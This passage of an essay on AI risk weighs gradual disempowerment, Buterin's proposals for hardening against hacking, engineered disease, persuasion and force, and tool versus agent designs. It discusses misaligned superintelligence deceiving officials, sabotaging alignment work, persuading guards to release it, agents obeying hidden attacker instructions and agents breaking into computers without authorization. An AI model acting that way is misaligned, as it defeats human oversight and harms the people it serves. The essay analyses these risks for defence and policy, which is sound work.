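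Kulveit replies that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but that would not be possible if nobody needed human labor. He also doubts that formal power guarantees real power. The British tax authority collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. A government's AIs might similarly serve the government as an institution rather than the officials nominally in charge. The comparison only partly supports Kulveit, though, because English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

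Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson thinks people whose habits made them miserable would lose status, while others would copy those who were doing well. As long as humans had most of the money, AIs would have to make things that humans wanted. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want, so an AI that produced most culture could change its customers' tastes.

Much of this depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks people could lose control even to AIs that did what their developers wanted and approved of. Davidson thinks such AIs would make the problem much less worrying, and that handing decisions to AIs that were well aligned and more competent than people could be good. He also questions whether AIs could stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of them would be working on alignment and would probably either solve the remaining problems or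 be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

The city's experience suggests that Kulveit has a point, because an AI can do exactly what each department asks and still leave the city unable to manage without it. But this dependence leaves people worse off only if the AI's choices also drift away from what residents want, and Davidson is right that such drift is much less likely if residents have truthful AIs to tell them about it.

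Davidson constructed a version of this case that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs, compete to sell AIs that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Truthful AIs are available, but most customers don't want them. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the idea that an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good as any other. Those who disagree start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

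### Would people resist?

Davidson suggests that people could deal with gradual disempowerment as it happened, because slow change would give them time to understand the problem. Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance almost entirely. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage its training data, and the Writers Guild of America demanded limits on its use in 2023. Many of the workers at risk this time are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

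Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they fear that governments with advanced AI could predict protests and stop them before they had any effect. Countries that limited AI might also become poorer and weaker than those that didn't. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less plausible, but the historical examples give little reason to think the resisters would win.

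### How much have people delegated so far?

In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues judged that individual humans still guided most economic activity and had delegated only a small share of economic choices to automated systems, in areas such as product recommendations, trading and logistics. This was an informed impression; they had not measured the share. They proposed tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and its role in courts, policymaking and security forces.

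Counting the companies that use AI would not show how much authority people have given it. One company might use AI to draft every memo but leave all the decisions to managers, while another might use it only to set prices but never check them. Jedlička's evidence is also indirect, since it consists of protests, union demands and opinion surveys, which indicate how people feel about AI.

### Which d/acc tools would help?

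Air filters, vaccines and secure computer chips would still work in the city that depended on its AI, but they would not help the council regain control of the budget. Other parts of d/acc are more relevant to that problem.

Tools for making decisions together apply most directly. Kulveit and colleagues recommend faster and more representative democratic processes, better ways for large groups to bargain, and conditional prediction markets, which forecast what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. The city council could use one to estimate whether water quality would suffer if it kept the AI's preferred supplier. The market would be useful if some traders had information that didn't come from the AI and the council could still act on the forecast.

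Buterin also wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Such an assistant could read the city's contracts on a resident's behalf, and Davidson thinks that giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests could solve many problems of oversight. But in the race ending of AI 2027, as Kokotajlo points out, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Local assistants are therefore more promising against gradual disempowerment by fairly well-aligned AIs than against a superintelligence that has deceived everyone. They could also make people more dependent on AI. In the podcast conversation *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems and why learning and thinking for oneself may become more important as AI improves.

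Spreading ownership of AI companies more widely would reduce the inequality that Davidson predicts, since most income would go to owners once wages had disappeared. But it might not give the owners control. In a scenario Christiano imagines, investors try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

Decentralization could also make it harder to agree on limits. Davidson is hopeful partly because only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate, and d/acc would increase that number. Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI will need international coordination, and that the more a limit costs, the harder people will try to get around it. The city might be willing to pay $5 million a year for a team that could replace its AI, but the expense would be much easier to justify if neighboring cities had to do the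 same.

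## The case that hardening the likely routes of attack changes the odds

Buterin's reply to AI 2027 argues that the scenario lets attack advance much faster than defense. In about three years, the leading AI goes from writing code to covering the prairies with factories, while hospitals, computer networks and city governments defend themselves much as they do today. Yet an infographic in the same scenario shows cures for cancer and aging, and even mind uploading, by 2029. Buterin thinks these advances are incompatible with defenses that barely change. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

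He therefore treats a leading AI's ability to dispose of humanity as something people can change. Cleaner air and more secure software reduce it, and letting one company get far ahead increases it. He doesn't promise humans a clean victory, and he says a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail could deter even an AI that already held a powerful position. He calls all of this speculative and says the case gets stronger the later superintelligence arrives.

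Opponents who expect AI to rebuild the world's industry by 2030 can't easily object that installing air filters would take too long. But the argument works only if the second-strongest AI is working for people, and Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would have such an AI.

The debate centers on four main ways an AI might attack. For each, the table lists the defenses that Buterin and others propose and the gaps that would remain even if those defenses worked as intended.

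| Route of attack | Main defenses | What they stop | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Software with mathematical proofs of its security, programs isolated from one another, chips that buyers can inspect | Break-ins that exploit programming mistakes | Orders from a trusted AI or a deceived employee, old equipment, errors in the stated security goal |
| Engineered disease | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, rapid detection, vaccines and immune boosters | Sustained airborne spread, including of unfamiliar germs | Mirror bacteria, poisoned food and water, repeated releases, unprotected places |
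| Persuasion | AI assistants loyal to their users, varied sources of information, decisions that need several people | Scams, false claims and pressure on one person | Arguments too difficult for the assistant to check |
| Physical force | Local police and anti-drone defenses under separate control | Small raids, or one command that disarms every city | A large robot army, existing nuclear weapons |

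### Engineered disease

Buterin thinks the quietly spreading germs in the race ending would do much less harm in a world with good biological defenses. He would clean the air, watch for unfamiliar viruses, test people automatically so that they learn within hours if they are infected, and strengthen the immune system with vaccines and other treatments. He suspects that easy gains remain, because humans evolved when the world had about 8 million people, who spent most of their time outdoors.

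A disease's basic reproduction number, R₀, is how many people an infected person infects on average when nobody has any immunity or protection. An outbreak dies out if the actual number, R, stays below 1. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the airways' immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18.

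Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, with a textbook R₀ of 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to an R of 0.67 to 1.0, so the measures would barely stop it. Buterin's factors are rough guesses, and he gives a range of 10 to 20 for the total reduction. With a tenfold reduction, measles would still spread, at an R of 1.2 to 1.8.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has the protection. If only a share *c* of people have it, then

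R = R₀(1 − *c* + *c*/18)

Here 1 − *c* is the share of people who catch and spread the disease as usual, and *c*/18 is the reduced contribution from protected people. At an R₀ of 15, the outbreak dies out only if *c* is more than about 98.8 percent. Protecting 95 percent of people would leave R at about 1.5, and protecting 90 percent would leave it at 2.25. A disease with an R₀ of 3, about as contagious as the first strain of Covid, would die out at 71 percent coverage.

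The 18 combines a protected person's lower chance of catching the disease with their lower chance of passing it on. The formula assumes that nobody is already immune and that people meet at random, so that protected and unprotected people mix evenly. But unprotected people often live near one another, and a town without filters or tests could have an outbreak at the full R₀ of 15 even if the rest of the country had both. On the other hand, a filter in a school protects every child there, including those whose parents would never have bought one.

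Multiplying the three factors also assumes that the measures don't prevent the same infections. Suppose 100 infections would normally occur, 20 at home and 80 elsewhere, and neither filters nor quarantine prevents those at home. Filters that cut the 80 to 5 would leave 25 in total, a fourfold reduction. Quarantine that cut the 80 to about 13 would leave 33, a threefold reduction. Using both would leave 20 infections at home and about 1 elsewhere, a reduction of about fivefold instead of twelvefold. These numbers are invented, and filters would probably help somewhat at home, but Buterin's 18 is too high if the measures overlap much.

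Detection might also fail. Without it, the other two measures would reduce transmission by a factor of 6, and a germ as contagious as measles would still spread at an R of 2 to 3. Buterin thinks his sensors would expose even a plan to release several germs and chemicals dangerous only in combination. But detecting a new genetic sequence wouldn't be enough, because somebody would also need to recognize a harmless-looking germ as part of a weapon.

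An R below 1 also offers less protection against an attacker who can keep releasing the germ. With an R₀ of 15 and full coverage, R would be 0.83, and each person the attacker infected directly would lead to about 6 infections, including their own. A terrorist with one vial would cause a small outbreak, but an AI with millions of drones might be able to infect so many people directly that it wouldn't need the disease to spread from person to person.

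Even so, defenses too weak to stop an epidemic can slow it greatly. In an outbreak that starts from one case, the fifth round of transmission would infect about 760,000 people at an R of 15. With 95 percent coverage, R would fall to 1.5 and that round would infect about 9.

Buterin's example of success involves a disease less contagious than measles. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, filters reduce transmission everywhere, and 60 percent of people wear masks when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. The pandemic disappears within two months. If the filters achieved his fourfold reduction and the 60 percent who cooperated infected nobody, these measures would stop any disease with an R₀ below 10, but not measles, whose R₀ is higher.

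Buterin admits that his biological defenses don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life. *ASI existential risk* (Michael Nielsen, 2025) describes mirror bacteria as hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the usual molecules, and reports that some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognize them. Buterin says neither weapon would give an AI the sudden, clean victory in the scenario. He also thinks it is easier to see how defenders with similar technology could counter them.

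Fire safety in some countries comes close to 98 percent coverage. The United States spent about $273 billion on fire safety in 2014 and lost another $55 billion to fires, for a total of roughly 1.9 percent of GDP. Most of this protection is invisible because it is part of the buildings. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) suggests that people could protect buildings against disease in a similar way. He credits Carl Shulman with the half-serious observation that laboratories for dangerous airborne germs cost only a few times as much per square foot as San Francisco real estate. But fire protection developed over a very long time, in response to fires that people survived.

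### What else has to go right

Filters and vaccines won't help if the AI can switch them off or persuade people not to use them. Buterin therefore says that his biological defenses depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, control physical security, including defenses against germs and drones, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
- The AI can't hack every country's or city's defenses and disable them immediately.
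- The AI doesn't control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to work on defense.

These conditions allow for some failures. If an AI took over Paris's defenses but not Lyon's, people in Lyon could still resist. But the conditions can also fail together. An AI that shaped what officials read could persuade them all to buy the same security system, and then one flaw in that system would expose every city that used it.

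Buterin spends more time on hacking and persuasion than on local control because, he says, pessimists tend to see defense against those two as hopeless.

### Software that attackers can't break into

Buterin thinks that defense has the advantage in software security in the long run, because developers can examine their code before attackers do. If only the attacker had a superintelligent bug finder, it would find a great many bugs. Once such tools were publicly available, developers could run them on every new version before release, and attackers would be searching code that an equally good tool had already searched. Many security professionals instead think that truly secure software is impossible, and that the best anyone can do is fix bugs quickly and deter attackers by threatening to hack them back.

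As evidence, he cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code among teams that use the best security methods. The figures come from a survey that he had an AI research tool compile, so they are not strong evidence. A falling rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer bugs. If the rate drops by a factor of ten while programs become ten times longer, an attacker has as many bugs to find as before.

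The argument is weaker if the attacker's AI is much better than the developer's. Testing only shows that a program survived the attacks somebody tried, and a smarter attacker may try others. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. If the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, even a smarter attacker can't find an exception. Buterin returned to this subject in May 2026, when most discussion of AI and security was about how easily AI could find flaws. He expects AI-assisted verification to become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity, according to *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026).

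Work on verified software in 2026 gives some idea of how far this might go. Kim Morrison, a core developer of the proof language Lean, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to write a file compression library in about two months and 660 sessions. A central theorem states that compressing any file smaller than one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that 105 million runs of fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, exposed no memory vulnerabilities in the library. They did expose a way to disrupt the service through a part that nobody had verified, and a bug in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs.

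*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* identifies the runtime bug as a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets a program write outside the memory set aside for it. Hackers have often used such mistakes to take over computers. The proof was useful, but it covered only one layer. To protect a power station, engineers would also have to secure the runtime, the operating system and the chips. Buterin accepts this and wants factories that make critical hardware to build verification into the manufacturing process from the start.

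He names two kinds of bugs that would survive even with excellent tools. Some occur because human intentions are complicated, and it is hard to state exactly what a program should do. Others will remain in software that isn't critical to security, because companies will use better tools to write more features or save money. He argues that neither exception applies to stopping an attacker from taking control of "the thing keeping us alive".

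The exception about intentions seems hard to rule out even there. A proof might establish that only authorized users can open a dam's gates, but not that the operators were wise to authorize an AI. People would still have to check that the theorem matches what they wanted. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes this task look more manageable, since a person needs to follow only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, not every line of the proof. The exception for less important software also matters if critical systems rely on that software. A flawless control program could still open the dam's gates if a cheap water-level sensor gave it a false reading.

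Buterin has another reply to people who doubt that software can be secure. AI 2027 imagines 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If all of them together couldn't write code without security flaws, he says, superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a good answer to someone who thinks secure code is impossible, but not to someone who thinks the copies could write it and would choose not to.

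Some researchers argue for hardening on the grounds that any intelligence has limits. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their report for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out that a superintelligence would still be subject to the laws of physics, computation and information. Intelligence alone wouldn't let it guess a long, random encryption key, for instance, though it might be able to persuade someone to hand the key over. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, human attackers have already defeated several of the report's proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, crossed an air gap, the physical separation between a computer and outside networks.

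### An analyst on the user's side

More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky tested whether people could resist an AI's arguments. He played an AI trying to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to let it out of an imaginary box, and he often succeeded. The gatekeepers sometimes held firm, and the RAND report cites this uncertainty as a reason for hope. An organization could require several people to agree before anyone bypassed a safeguard. If an AI had a 20 percent chance of persuading each of five guards, and the chances were independent, it would persuade all five about once in 3,000 attempts. But the chances would not be independent if the AI found one argument that worked on nearly everyone, or if the guards talked to one another.

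Buterin would give each person an AI to examine the messages they receive. He expects that people facing a superintelligent persuader alone would lose, but that they might hold out with help from a slightly less capable AI. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's own phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. Buterin thinks the market for protection against scams could support more ambitious versions. He also welcomes the breakup of the internet into smaller communities, because many separate conversations would be harder for an AI to dominate than one.

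A weaker AI analyst could be useful because exposing a trick can be easier than inventing it. Suppose an AI tells a defense minister that a rival country is building a new weapon and that the armed forces must stop asking humans to approve each strike. The analyst could check the AI's satellite pictures against other sources, point out missing evidence, and suggest waiting a day. It would be much less useful if the warning depended on new physics that only the stronger AI understood, because the minister would then have to choose which AI to trust.

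Buterin concedes that giving everyone such an analyst within a few years would be very difficult. But he points out that if the crucial decisions all fall within one election cycle, as in AI 2027, it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and company programmers who make them. Many of the people he knows in such positions already consult several AIs. Kokotajlo doesn't think this smaller goal is realistic either. In his scenario, the only other AIs nearly as capable belong to DeepCent, and American leaders would have no reason to trust a Chinese company's analyst, which would be misaligned anyway.

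### Surviving the first strike and winning the war

Kokotajlo says defenses could succeed in a weak sense, by preventing the AI from destroying its opponents in one decisive strike, or in a strong sense, by preventing it from winning the war that follows. He agrees that Buterin's measures could succeed in the weak sense if the three conditions held, but he doesn't think they would succeed in the strong sense.

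In his example of France, secure networks would keep the power on, but the country would still have to defeat the American and Chinese robot armies, and filters and proofs can't make up for a shortage of factories.

AI 2027 depicts a tidy massacre, but Kokotajlo's gut feeling is that real events would be messier, as history usually is. He says the authors were under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He can imagine a chaotic war instead, but he considers the situation grim either way once a company and a government have trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

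Buterin could answer that the AI might not control one united army. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, read the condition about local control to mean that if different AIs ran different police forces, even the United States might lack a single military force for Consensus-1 to command. Finnveden doubted that police forces could stand up to a national army, but he thought the government might buy AI from several companies and use different systems to run different military units. That would help only if the systems didn't join forces.

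The commentary on the RAND report considers a related problem, an AI that kills 1 percent of the population as a demonstration and frightens everyone else into submission. To prevent this, defenders would have to protect nuclear and chemical weapons, water supplies, power plants and self-driving cars, among much else. Even if they protected all of these, they might still be vulnerable to a weapon based on new science, as the atomic bomb was in 1945. The commentary still favors trying, and recommends giving fewer people access to dangerous weapons and requiring more people to approve their use.

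Kokotajlo and Buterin are partly answering different questions. Buterin set a standard well below a clean human victory, and Kokotajlo mostly grants that defenses could meet it. The value of meeting it depends on whether the prospect of a long war would deter the AI, and on whether the survivors could use the time they gained. France's secure power grid would be far more valuable if other countries with capable AIs could still come to France's aid.

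### The danger of power itself

Nielsen's reason for supporting defensive work applies even if AI never turns against people. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give, no matter who used it. His main worry is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that some such technology exists, although it also includes expensive and difficult technologies. Superintelligence could uncover in a few years dangers that would otherwise take centuries to find.

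Nielsen illustrates the human side of this with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse and ran programs to develop chemical and biological weapons. Their attacks killed dozens of people but fell far short of their aims. A cult with a superintelligent adviser might be much more competent.

Nielsen rejects a simple division between misuse and misalignment because he thinks such power is dangerous in anyone's hands. He regards loss of control as a special case of a larger problem, too much destructive power in one place. In his view, focusing only on rogue AI can lead people who find that scenario implausible to dismiss the whole danger, and people who fear it to work only on alignment. Much alignment research also makes AI more pleasant and profitable, which speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

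Nielsen again compares the problem to fire. Societies protect against fire by changing houses, with better materials, alarms and building codes, rather than by designing matches that can't burn them. He calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", meaning changes that make the world outside the AI safer. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than aligning the systems themselves, and companies have little reason to pay for it. He also warns that the ability to defend against new threats doesn't automatically grow as fast as the ability to discover them, since defense often requires whole institutions to change.

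Nielsen's argument gives people who doubt that AI will rebel a reason to support hardening, but it is a weaker answer to Kokotajlo. Unlike a match, a misaligned superintelligence could study the building code, look for a room without a sprinkler, and advise the fire department. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes made a similar objection to Nielsen, arguing that if one AI is going to dominate the world, aligning it has to be the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment is necessary but secondary, and that the market will pay for plenty of it, so an extra person can usually do more good elsewhere. He admits that he doesn't see a complete path to making decentralized defense work.

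His argument also raises a problem for Buterin, who wants advanced AI to spread widely enough that nobody gets far ahead. Buterin thinks hostility to open models becomes more dangerous if defense is feasible, and Kokotajlo agreed. But Nielsen describes an experiment in which Kevin Esvelt's research group spent only a few hundred dollars modifying an open model to make it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Nielsen tentatively favors open models, partly because outsiders can test them more thoroughly. Widespread access would be less dangerous if the filters and sensors were already in place, but refitting a country's buildings takes years, and companies can release a model in a day.

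## The case for keeping AI as tools that people steer

Buterin wants to harden the world against AI, but he would also prefer that developers not build AI that might attack it. An AI that drafts a reply to an email and then waits is a tool, while one that runs a company's correspondence for a year, deciding for itself whom to write to and what to promise, is an agent. Advocates of tool AI argue that tools could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI, while the danger of a takeover comes mainly from agents.

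Instrumental convergence gives an AI a motive to seek power only if it has goals to pursue over time. An AI email tool has no plans that closing the program would disrupt, so it would have no reason to seek power for itself. It could still give bad advice, and people could still use it for fraud.

### From tools to a merged intelligence

In 2025, Buterin described a three-step path, adding that the idea was far from original to him. In his view, developers should build tools today instead of highly autonomous agents. Next, they should tighten the feedback between people and AI with virtual reality, brain-computer interfaces, and devices that read muscles' electrical signals. Eventually, superintelligence would be a close combination of humans and machines.

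AI drawing programs show what Buterin means by a tool. In 2023 most of them made a whole picture from one instruction. He preferred AI versions of Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture. He told Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview that he often needed 20 rounds of erasing and redrawing to get a particular image, while someone who only wants to impress people can accept the first attempt. So a tool can be the better product when users know what they want but can't fit it all into one instruction.

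Buterin also thinks frequent feedback is safer, because people who guide each step have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI. But he doesn't think ordinary tools will be enough. He expects someone to build a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government could stop every small group with a few powerful chips. He thinks no group of humans using tools with their hands could compete with it. Brain-computer interfaces could cut the delay between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically or upload their minds to computers, where they could protect themselves by making backups.

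He admits that the later stages get weird and may be irreversible, and that devices that read from and write to people's minds are dangerous in the wrong hands. He would like a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work instead of companies with secret designs.

Buterin also wants to keep AI as a tool because he dislikes the alternative. When he asked people to name an appealing future with superintelligent AI, most chose Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live comfortably while AIs called Minds run everything. Buterin thinks the humans in these books are little more than pets. Wiblin was less troubled, since he had enjoyed his childhood without understanding what his parents were doing. Buterin replied that many people with more than $10 million keep working because they want to do something important. Wiblin suspected that such people get more attention than those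 who are happy with a quiet family life.

### Making users pay for the damage

Buterin wants developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of new forms of self-sustaining intelligent life. A mecha is a giant robot that a person pilots from inside. A suit that regularly responds to its wearer's intentions won't cause a catastrophe unless the wearer wants one.

Buterin thinks the law could encourage AI that people steer by making users liable for the harm their AIs cause. Users decide exactly how to use a model, which developers often can't predict. If a shipping company had to pay for any harm its AI caused, it would want an AI that its staff could follow and correct, and developers would have a reason to sell it one. Buterin also prefers user liability because it gives developers less reason to keep models secret or spy on their customers.

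Holding users liable is difficult because many couldn't pay for a disaster and some would be anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company has enough money for liability to matter. He accepts that developers and the companies that run AI services should also bear some responsibility. He suggests extending liability to people whose equipment an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would encourage them to secure their systems.

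Suppose an agent saves a company $2 million a year but has a 1 percent annual chance of causing $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not use the agent. But a company with only $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $500,000 a year and it would still profit from using the agent. Compulsory insurance could help when a company can't cover the damage, but not in a takeover, since there might be no court left to order payment. Liability would reduce the risk of a takeover only if the agents most likely to take over were also more likely to cause smaller accidents.

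It would also do little about militaries. Buterin thinks they are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and governments tend to exempt them from safety rules.

Liability partly answers a question from Nielsen (2023), who asked in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* how Buterin would change the market to make safety more profitable. Markets usually supply too little of things that protect everyone, and Nielsen noted that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He thought that appealing to developers' values might not be enough.

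### What other designs leave out

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described an alternative to a single superintelligent agent, which he called "comprehensive AI services". Separate systems would translate documents, design chips, diagnose diseases and develop new AI services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, but no one system would have long-term aims for the world. A service designing a bridge with a fixed deadline and a fixed amount of computing power, for example, has little to gain from seizing more resources.

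Somebody would still have to connect the services. If a city used an AI to choose the bridge's designer, hire the builders and manage repairs for the next thirty years, that AI would be an agent even if every service it used was harmless. Buterin mentions a related design, the Open Agency Architecture, which separates planning, acting and interpreting information, with feedback from a variety of people between them. This would keep the AI from managing the whole bridge project alone, but each stage would have to wait for people. Unlike in Drexler's picture, companies now train general models that can do many of these jobs.

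In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions but take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to produce the answers, taking account of how uncertain the theories are. If a company asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, the AI might put the probability at 12 percent. It would have no goal that depended on whether the company sold the drug, so it should have no reason to slant its answer.

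Bengio and colleagues would also use this system to check agents that other people build. Before an agent could change the settings on a power grid, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the change would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. But someone could misuse the Scientist AI to build an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and having a computer carry out each answer. Safety would therefore depend partly on who could use the system and what they connected it to.

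Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. That is much less than the roughly $100 million Wiblin thought OpenAI had spent on GPT-4. But Buterin noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its v3 model for only $6 million. LawZero may be able to afford a convincing demonstration, but it would find it much harder to keep up with companies that train the most capable agents.

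Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, would permit some agents. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist is highly intelligent, but only in one field. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but responds only when prompted. None of them combines all three properties, which a system would need to outmaneuver people in general.

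Aguirre wants governments to prevent the full combination by limiting the computing power that developers use. He proposes caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. He would also impose strict liability on developers whose systems are high in all three qualities, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

Unfortunately, autonomy is easy to add to a chatbot. A short program can feed the chatbot's answers back to it and let it carry out commands. A developer released Auto-GPT, which did this with GPT-4, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out in 2023. It worked poorly, mostly because GPT-4 wasn't good enough at long tasks. If a chatbot were already superintelligent, its lack of autonomy would offer much less protection than a protein program's lack of knowledge about anything except proteins.

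### Would agents win anyway?

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools. Tools have to wait for people, which makes them slower and more expensive. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose actions that help them learn. A tool can analyze the results a laboratory gives it, but an agent can also pick the next experiment, decide which calculations deserve more time, and try again when something fails.

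How much human approval slows an AI down depends on how often people intervene. Suppose a programming job takes 100 steps, the AI needs two seconds for each one, and a person needs a minute to approve a step. The AI could finish alone in a little over 3 minutes, but with approval at every step the job would take about 103 minutes. If the person approved only the five most important steps, it would take about 8 minutes. Many companies might accept that delay to avoid expensive mistakes. But someone has to choose those steps, and if a misaligned AI did, it could leave out the one that needed checking.

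Buterin conceded much of the argument in 2023. He called the world of *Star Trek*, where humans command starships with highly intelligent computers, an incredibly unstable equilibrium. Civilizations that let the machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control, because the machines would know more and think better than the humans. The machines might also take control themselves. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old and to consider whether, given a long time to talk, they could persuade the child to sign a paper freeing them. He hadn't run the experiment, but his instinct was a strong yes.

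The adult in this example wants to be free, but a tool with no aims of its own would not try to persuade anybody. So the example is a better argument against commanding superintelligent agents than against using superintelligent tools. The competition between civilizations is a problem in either case.

Nielsen thought Buterin's claim needed caveats. Chess is very competitive and programs are vastly better at it than people, yet people still run it and the programs show no sign of taking over the world championship. People keep chess for themselves because they care who plays it. But a shipping company's customers mostly care whether the parcel arrives, and if an army kept humans in charge, no referee would disqualify an enemy that put AI in charge.

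Some people inside the industry expect organizations to keep giving AI more control. In his December 2026 blog post *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon. Roon wrote that dealing with the "machine world" had been the best predictor of any organization's success in recent decades, and that organizations end up giving more of themselves to it whatever they originally wanted. Mowshowitz opposes handing control to AI, but he considers most of the alternatives worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI at all.

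### The move to agents

Developers have not followed Buterin's advice. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes 2025 as the year AI agents rose to prominence. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could do software tasks that would take a person hours, and ordinary programmers began to notice. In 2026, some agents acted without authorization and broke into other companies' computers.

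Programming suits agents well because a computer can quickly test whether code works. Legal strategies and school curricula are harder to check automatically, so agents may spread more slowly there. People can also use agents somewhat like tools. Kim Morrison, for example, averaged about 11 sessions a day with Claude Code while building the verified compression library, and could change its direction each time.

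In 2025, Buterin criticized the industry's interest in "agentic" AI, arguing that systems with more human input produce safer and better results, according to Akolkar's *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead*. In February 2026, a developer called Sigil announced an agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. Buterin replied that it was wrong to lengthen the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. He said that lengthening it currently produces worthless content instead of solving useful problems, and that once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, doing so will raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity.

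A month later, *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (Buterin, 2026) compared good AI to a bicycle for the mind, rather than a car whose passenger goes to sleep. Buterin did not reject agents completely. An agent with the key to someone's digital wallet might get tricked online even if its only job was to buy coffee, so its owner should decide which actions it can take alone, which need a person's approval, and which an independent AI should check. This is close to approving five steps out of 100. Buterin conceded that his kind of AI would be harder to scale to "$10 trillion within two years", but thought most people would find it more agreeable.

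Some of Buterin's other ideas would give agents a larger role. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* describes his February 2026 proposal for "AI stewards", which would learn from a person's past actions and vote for them in online organizations that manage shared money and rules. Turnout in these organizations is low, and a steward could vote when its owner wouldn't bother. BeTrueCore objects that people should cast their own votes, with cryptography to keep those votes private. In a talk in Singapore, reported by FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), Buterin predicted that agents would become the usual way to use a blockchain and might deal with one another directly, replacing today's apps. He also warned that agents could misunderstand their users or obey instructions an attacker had hidden in a message.

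An owner who checked a steward's votes every week would still be steering it, but stewards appeal mainly to people who don't want to follow every vote and so are unlikely to check. Even Buterin seems to find it hard to avoid using agents for tasks that people would otherwise neglect.

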